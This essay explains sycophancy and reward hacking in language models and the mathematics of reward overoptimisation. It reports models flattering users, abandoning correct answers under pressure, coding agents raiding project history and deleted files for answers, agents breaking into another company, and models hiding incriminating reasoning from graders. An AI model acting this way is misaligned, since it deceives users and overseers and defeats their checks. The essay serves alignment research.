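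A rerun of the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model gave both models the full story and used a newer language model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When the newer model was used with the story cut as in the original, accuracy remained close to chance. The rerun didn't include the human study, so nobody knows whether evaluators would still have accepted more of the remaining wrong answers.

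The two results are consistent if the flaw in the code counts as part of the feedback process. A reward model that isn't given the story can't score a true answer above a plausible one, and the original training produced plausible ones. Once the reward depended on the story, the same kind of training produced more correct answers. Wen and colleagues' own control experiment supports this, since training on the true reward improved correctness and produced a model that misled people far less often. The critics mainly object that ordinary developers wouldn't withhold the story.

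The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and its limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But most of the descriptions were complete, and a reward based on two easy tests is fairly similar to the checks that busy people make.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a similar problem reached ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed the use of memory and newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

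The updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI's checks before the release had mostly looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. This is weak evidence of quality, because the new reward had trained the model to win roughly the kind of approval that the trial measured. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in its first statement, which is quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),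 a thread on its community forum. The chatbots that advised shoppers went wrong in the same way when they were rated before the purchase.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and OpenAI changed too many things at once for anyone to isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the episode shows that changing the mix of rewards can alter a widely used model's behaviour within one update. It also shows that better judges were available, since testers suspected a problem beforehand and OpenAI recognised it within days.

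### Deferring and backing down

A model that changes its answer less often may simply have been surer of it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated how far a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They call the second quantity the gap. If a is the model's own answer and x is the answer somebody suggests, then

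gap = log p(a) − log p(x)

The push is how much the suggestion shrinks the gap. The model answers x only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the suggested wrong answer 5%, a gap of about 2.9 in log probability. Another gives them 99% and 0.5%, a gap of about 5.3. If the suggestion narrows the first model's gap by 2 and the second's by 4, both keep their answers. Counting changed answers would then show no sycophancy in either model, even though the suggestion moved the second twice as far.

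Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from before and after post-training, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models had seven or eight billion weights. When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the models that had only been through pre-training shifted towards B. They shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. The team made ten such comparisons between sources for each family and question set, and in 196 of the 200 cases the same source had more influence before and after post-training. Much of the shift had nothing to do with deference, though, because a sentence that merely listed B as one of the options had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

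Backing down in conversation was different. When the user questioned a correct answer without giving a reason or an alternative, pre-trained models mostly kept it, and almost always did so when they had held it firmly. The finished models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. When the user's objection named a wrong answer, the finished models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had got right. In most of them, holding an answer firmly made switching only slightly less likely, but one version of Qwen2.5 switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

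A user's disagreement is some evidence that an answer is wrong, so a model should take it into account. But it should then abandon weak answers more often than strong ones. Yao and colleagues count it as compliance when a model abandons both equally often, which is a better test than whether the model changes its answer at all.

Their experiments use only the first letter of a multiple-choice answer. The models are old by 2026 standards and don't reason before answering.

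### Are newer models less sycophantic?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts an early finding by Perez and colleagues that larger language models repeated a user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones. Yao and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion weights on one set of questions, and suggestions still swayed the models' answers at every size.

Developers have since trained against sycophancy more directly. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. But it gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The corrective examples may have fitted a cruder rule, "disagree more", as with the image models that learned to resist misleading cues. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 more often says it may be taking a test, which makes good test results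 harder to interpret.

Researchers also have no agreed measure of sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways researchers define it in practice. They write that none of this research examines whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. Yao and colleagues' separate results for claims and objections suggest that a model can improve on one definition while staying the same on another.

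### Gaming automatic tests

Reward hacking, the programming equivalent of flattery, means earning a test's reward without doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks with tools and opportunities to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, GPT-4o cheated in 0.9% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The most capable of these models cheated least, but the models came from different companies and were trained differently, so size may have had little to do with it.

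*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found less reassuring behavior when it tested leading coding models on hard, unseen problems in a setting designed to block shortcuts. Nearly all of them tried to find the answer instead of working it out. They searched the project's history for the original fix, then tried to recover deleted files from its storage, and finally looked through the rest of the computer for hidden tests or a newer copy of the program. The study did not include OpenAI's GPT models or the Qwen models.

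The attempts clustered on the hardest problems, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. A model that can solve a task has little need to cheat, so a low rate of cheating on manageable tasks is weak evidence of how it behaves when stuck. *Coding or Cheating?* attributes the behaviour to earlier training environments where the answer could be found. On this account, the model learned a habit of searching for the answer and keeps doing so when the search no longer works.

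OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks. Astra also scored 0.0% on a test that tempts models to cheat on hard problems, according to the news site Transformer. The test essentially recreates the conditions before an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

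The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident, was not encouraged by the sudden drop. After a known failure, developers have a strong incentive to train against similar situations, so a score of zero could mean that the model has lost its general tendency to cheat, or only that it has learned not to cheat in situations like the test. OpenAI later added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

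Recent models do better on their developers' tests, but it isn't clear how much of this comes from scale. OpenAI credits changes to both its pre-training data and its grading during reinforcement learning. Because the feedback changed too, the improvement doesn't show that a larger or broader training set would have achieved the same with the old grading.

These tests also work only if somebody knows the right answer or can recognise the cheating. Falling rates of sycophancy and cheating are therefore good evidence for the optimistic side when people can recognise the errors, but not when every evaluator would approve of the wrong answer.

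### Four explanations

The model may not know the right answer. This is plausible for many of Wen and colleagues' questions, since the story model had seen only the beginning of the story. Similarly, *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, since the model may have made an honest mistake. But ignorance can't explain why a model that can name a poem's author accepts the wrong one, or why it gives up an answer it was nearly certain of.

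Another possibility is that the model imitates agreeable text. In ordinary writing, a professor's claim is more often followed by agreement than by a correction, and a model that predicts text would learn this without any ratings. The behavior of Yao and colleagues' pre-trained models fits this explanation when the claim is in the prompt, but not when a user merely objects, because the models then usually kept their answers.

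The models began backing down in the next stage, when developers trained them to imitate sample answers. In the Tülu-3 family, the habit was strongest after this stage, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo-2 family, it grew at every stage. So a model can learn to back down without being rewarded for approval, though people or older models may have written the sample answers in an agreeable style that raters had liked.

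A third explanation is that the model pursues approval. Rewards based on approval made some forms of sycophancy worse in Claude 2's reinforcement learning and in the GPT-4o update, which is some evidence for this explanation. But such rewards could also strengthen a habit of agreeing without giving the model any goal that involves ratings.

In most conversations, the user who states a view is also the person who rates the answer, so the two explanations predict the same behaviour. They would come apart if the model knew that somebody else, with different beliefs, would do the rating. Suppose the model gives the right answer when nobody states a view:

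| Beliefs of the user and the rater | If the model seeks the rater's approval | If it agrees with whoever it talks to | If it aims at the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wrong, rater right | right answer | wrong answer | right answer |
| User right, rater wrong | wrong answer | right answer | right answer |
| Both wrong | wrong answer | wrong answer | right answer |

The second row is the most useful, because only a model that seeks the rater's approval would give the wrong answer there. Sharma's and Yao's experiments contain many cases like the third row but none like the second. The test would also have to tell the model who the rater is without looking like a test.

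The remaining explanation, which seems to fit best so far, is that truth, agreement and approval all have some influence, and the result depends on their strengths in each case. The preference data rewarded both truthfulness and agreement, and Qwen2.5 backed down much less often as its certainty increased. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) adds some evidence from inside a model. It analysed 948 situations involving social pressure and three supposed kinds of sycophancy. A classifier that saw only the text of the replies identified the kind with 58% accuracy, but the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly from the 14th layer onwards. The three kinds respond most strongly to different inputs, so part of this separation may reflect the situation the model was in rather than a different reason for giving in. Even so, similar replies can have different causes,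 and a fix for one may not affect the others.

### Does the model have approval as a goal?

A model that gave the truthful answer in every case in the table might still value the truth only as a way to earn ratings, if it expected the rater to learn the truth eventually. Behaviour on a limited set of cases can't rule this out, so researchers also look at what models reason about and represent.

The most direct evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test result. Metagaming is much better evidence than flattery that a model is interested in the grade, because the model mentions the grade. But the absence of metagaming is becoming less informative, since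 OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

Researchers could also compare ordinary models with one whose aim they know. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a model deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it does so. Researchers can use it to check that a method for finding hidden aims succeeds where it should.

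Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had been almost perfect (an AUROC of 0.993) at detecting when a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs on a secret signal was doing so. On their own programming model, which was trained on easy tests, the probe did little better than guessing. They concluded that misleading behaviour that arises by itself may differ from planted behaviour. A simpler explanation is also possible. The planted model had learned when to write bad code, whereas the model trained on easy tests may often not have represented its program as wrong, which would have left the probe nothing to detect.

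## How much does the remaining difference matter?

Suppose that varied data and careful labelling have left only a handful of candidates, including "good" and "good according to the developers' best judgment". This is arguably good news. Separating k candidates takes about log₂(k) yes-or-no answers if each question splits them roughly in half, so ten answers are enough for a thousand candidates. The remaining candidates also agree on ordinary cases, because the labels would have ruled out any that didn't, so an AI that adopted the wrong one might book trains and repair software for years without anyone noticing.

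### Letting a person choose

To ask a useful question, developers need a case on which the remaining candidates disagree. Some methods look for such cases by training several models to fit the same labels but disagree on other examples. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier methods of this kind. One penalises the models for relying on the same features. The other gives a single network several outputs and trains them to make predictions on unlabelled examples that are as independent of one another as possible.

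Their own method, ACE, was applied to the game in which agents learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. After ordinary training, ACE recorded the opening moves in 50 levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any reward there. It then produced two reward functions that fitted the original training, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person can look at one high-scoring picture for each function and choose the one that shows success. The agent then trains on the chosen function.

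| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, aiming at the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.7% |

A single bit of information increased the agent's lead over random rightward movement more than fourfold. The agent still missed the coin in over a quarter of the levels, and ACE is proprietary, so the result is hard for outsiders to check.

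The person could answer because a coin and a wall look different in a picture. If the choice were between goodness and approval, the developers would pick the outcome that looks good to them, just as User2 presses the button for a convincing fake. They can choose correctly only when they can see the difference, or when somebody describes it honestly in terms they understand. The main difficulty is therefore making the difference clear to them, rather than the number of bits required.

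### A mixture of aims

Without any human answer, the third agent in the table did better than standard training by pursuing both candidates. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre hopes for something similar from training on ratings. Such training reinforces a mix of "do what looks good" and "do what is good", so he expects the AI to be motivated partly by doing what is good. That motive would count against ruthless plans, such as taking over the world to control what the raters see.

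In CoinRun, an agent can take the coin and then run to the wall, so it gives up little by serving both aims. Where the aims conflict, mixing them protects people only if the wrong aim can't score high enough to outweigh the harm. Suppose an AI ranks plans by the average of their goodness and their approval. An honest plan scores 8 on both. A fraudulent plan scores 10 for approval and −20 for goodness, an average of −5, so the AI rejects it. But if approval has no upper limit, and the AI can write a rating of 1,000 into the database, the fraudulent plan averages 490 and the AI chooses it over the honest one.

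Wentworth doubts that much of the second aim would survive training. Tyre had pointed out that an AI would get terrible ratings in a simulation if it locked its raters into suits that forced them to press "thumbs up". Wentworth answers that an AI with a good model of its own training could avoid the suits just because it expects the real people outside the simulation to mark it down. Outside the simulation, an AI seeking high ratings would have a reason to use the suits. The penalty would then have reinforced the pursuit of ratings without teaching the AI to leave people free.

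If an early concern for people did take hold, as Tyre hopes, the AI would have a reason to protect it from further training. He calls this scenario bizarre, but he has a better example in human evolution, which made people care about status but not much about how many descendants they have. People still pursue status successfully in careers that didn't exist when the drive evolved. This is some evidence that an early aim can last and carry over to new circumstances, although Tyre suspects he picked the example because it worked.

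### Slightly wrong everywhere, or badly wrong somewhere

Tyre also asks why a slightly wrong reward should be catastrophic. Wentworth agrees that it needn't be. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Wentworth sees this as a problem of generalisation rather than approximation, since an approximation that is accurate everywhere causes no trouble.

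This is easy to prove if "accurate" means that the rating a(x) of an option x is never more than C away from its true value f(x). Let x* be the best option and x′ the best-rated one. Then

f(x′) ≥ a(x′) − C ≥ a(x*) − C ≥ f(x*) − 2C

The best-rated option is therefore at most 2C worse than the best option, no matter how many options the AI has. Wentworth adds that larger errors can be harmless for options whose true value and rating are both very low, since an optimiser has no reason to choose them.

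Suppose the ratings are right except for one option in a million, which is terrible but gets a far higher rating than any correctly rated option. Someone who picks the best-rated of ten random options will end up with a terrible one about once in 100,000 attempts. A system that picks the best-rated of ten million will end up with one 99.995% of the time. The ratings have the same error rate in both cases, and a test on random cases would probably miss the errors.

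As a counterexample, Tyre describes setting himself a target at 20 of reading more pages a day, then drifting towards light, quick books. He saw this as a poor approximation that had nothing to do with generalisation, but it fits Wentworth's description quite well. Page counts presumably tracked what Tyre cared about among the books he was already reading, but failed badly for the thrillers he turned to because of the target.

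Wentworth expects a powerful AI's bad region to be much stranger. If the AI has learned to aim for what a person would approve of after seeing a few snapshots of the world, it can arrange what the snapshots show and do anything with the rest of the world.

### Picking the best-rated of many

A high correlation between ratings and goodness doesn't show which situation the developers are in. Let goodness V be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the rating be U = V + X, where X is an independent error with mean 0 and variance 0.1. The correlation between rating and goodness is then 1/√1.1, or about 0.95.

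If the errors are normal too, a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the expected goodness of an option with rating u:

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / ( Var(V) + Var(X) ) = u / 1.1

The best rating among 1,000 options averages about 3.40, so the expected goodness of the top-rated option is about 3.09. With perfect ratings it would be 3.24, so the errors lower it by 0.15. Choosing from more options keeps improving the result.

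Next, suppose the ratings are exactly right for 999 options in 1,000 and 10 points too high for the remaining one. The variance of the error is again about 0.1, and the correlation is again about 0.95.

| Options to choose from | Goodness with perfect ratings | With normal errors | With a rare error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
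| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With 1,000 options, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and if one is, it practically always wins. With a million, about 1,000 options are overrated by the same 10 points, so choosing the highest-rated option again means choosing the best of those. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly notes that adding a constant to every score does no harm because it doesn't change the order of the options. It also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that selecting harder on an imperfect score can bring steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate fall, or a fall followed by a recovery.

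The recovery in the table depends on the error having a maximum size, which a heavy-tailed error doesn't have. Its extreme values are rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution. If the error follows a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, and again has variance 0.1, the highest-rated of a million options typically has a rating of around 20. Its expected goodness is only about 0.2, so nearly all of that rating is error.

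### Holding a model close to its starting point

Developers usually guard against bad rewards by penalising a model for moving away from its starting point. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where Q(x) is the probability of reply x before training and P(x) the probability after it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this penalty can make up for errors in the reward. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means that

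e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

If the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model and has a finite mean, then some policy provably earns an average reward as high as you like while diverging from that model as little as you like. If true quality is light-tailed, that policy ends up no better than the original model.

For example, suppose the chance that a reply scores above x is 1/x³. A model can add about 10 points to its average by giving a 10,000-point reply once in every 1,000 replies. Such replies originally occurred once in a trillion, so the divergence is about 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or 0.02. Giving a million-point reply once in every 100,000 replies adds the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.0003. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), either change would require a divergence of about 10.

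The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, which is normal for language models, but it doesn't assume that the error is independent of quality. However, it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which might still bring good results. A bounded reward rules out the problem, but capping large rewards can cause other harm. For example, a share-trading AI with capped rewards would have no reason to care about enormous losses.

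An encouraging theorem also shows that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. This can fail when error depends on quality. In one counterexample, errors average zero at every level of quality, but they are large for mediocre answers and absent for all others. The highest ratings then go almost entirely to mediocre answers, and selecting more strictly by rating doesn't improve quality.

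Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and also searched for texts with extreme scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests that this catastrophe wasn't imminent for those models. But they expect errors in practice to depend on quality. In the comments on the Tyre–Wentworth dialogue, one reader objects to writing a rating as "value plus error" at all. If two functions agree in training more or less by coincidence, the "error" is just the difference between them outside training, and there is no reason for it to be well behaved.

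### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues produced the first careful measurements in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with six billion weights played the human and defined true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models and watched its true score. In one method, best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

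R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

As the distance d grows, the true score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The paper fitted this curve on up to 1,000 answers and confirmed it on up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the true score. A penalty on divergence only stopped the process earlier and did not improve the true score at a given distance, although this result may depend on the experiment's settings.

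Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model had seen. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for instance, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because the true score would then keep rising with the rating, as in the selection example.

How much more optimisation do extra labels allow? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for an idealised case in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent normal variable:

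gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

They tested this with a 70-billion-weight model as the source of truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score reached grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling √(ln M) from its value at 300,000 comparisons would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons. Growth in line with ln M fitted nearly as well in several tests, so the exact curve is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly. More data makes stronger optimisation safer, but very slowly.

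Choosing the data differently may help. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out which errors in a reward do the damage. If u is an answer's position in the reward model's ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, training multiplies the answer's probability by an amount proportional to e^(u/β), where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. With β = 0.1, the multiplier for the top answer is about 22,000 times the multiplier for the bottom one. Reversing the order of the best answers therefore looks harmless under light optimisation but ruins the result under strong optimisation. A reward model that ranks the top 10% of answers correctly comes close to the ideal result at moderate divergence from the original model, even if it misjudges all the others.

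They then had GPT-4.1 write marking criteria, and refined these by comparing excellent answers. On medical questions, the trained model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 21.7% with the initial criteria to 34.4% with criteria refined on varied, excellent answers. This agrees with Wentworth's point that accuracy matters most for the outputs the optimiser is moving towards. It also means that human effort should go to the answers people find hardest to judge.

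All three studies use the same model to supply the labels and define the truth. They measure how a reward model departs from its labels, an error that better data can correct. Gao and colleagues state that the gap between the labels and what people want is another source of overoptimisation, and that their setup leaves it out. A real system whose raters make predictable errors would have both problems.

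*Better Call Reward* (2026) comes closer to an outside standard, because it tracks accuracy on legal questions. Between the 15th and 45th steps of training, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The model had learned to avoid committing to an answer. Accuracy fell on all 16 kinds of task, and the divergence from the starting model never passed 0.01 at the three points measured. Three early measurements are too few to trace a curve, but they show that training can raise reward and lower accuracy while the model is still very close to its starting point.

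Developers can slow the decline by collecting fresh labels as the model changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β·d·ln(k) to the true score in reinforcement learning. Ten rounds add 2.3·β·d, and a hundred add only twice that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports diminishing gains from retraining on updated feedback. It also reports the same decline in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Fresh labels from the same raters contain the same misconceptions.

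### What grows with ability

Some differences stay harmless however capable the AI becomes. These include a constant added to every rating, an error that is small for every available option (by the 2C argument), mistakes about the order of terrible options, and differences that people don't care about, such as Tyre's happy emulations.

The difference between goodness and approval, by contrast, matters more as an AI becomes more capable. Even if its concept stays the same, the AI has more options to search, and some of them contain larger errors. An AI that can only buy fruit will rarely find anything that looks like a strawberry to User2 and isn't one. An AI that can manufacture objects can make excellent fakes, and one that understands User2 well enough might be able to convince them without any object at all. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Aouad and colleagues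 summarise a proof along these lines, which shows that an agent that optimises for outcomes very probably brings about a catastrophe if it has a large enough range of outcomes to choose from.

As an AI becomes more capable, it gets better at correcting its mistakes about the world, but this doesn't correct an error in its goals in the same way. An AI that is wrong about how much weight a bridge can hold will find out when the bridge collapses. But if an AI wants approval instead of goodness, winning approval by deception achieves its goal, so it has no failure to learn from. Knowing that its developers intended something else wouldn't by itself change that goal.

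Developers can respond by limiting the search, but this makes the expected result worse if the ratings were sound. In the selection example, cutting the options from 1,000 to 100 lowers the expected goodness from 3.1 to 2.4 when the errors are normally distributed, but raises it from 1.4 to 2.3 when one option in a thousand is badly overrated. Both cases are compatible with a correlation of 0.95 on ordinary cases.
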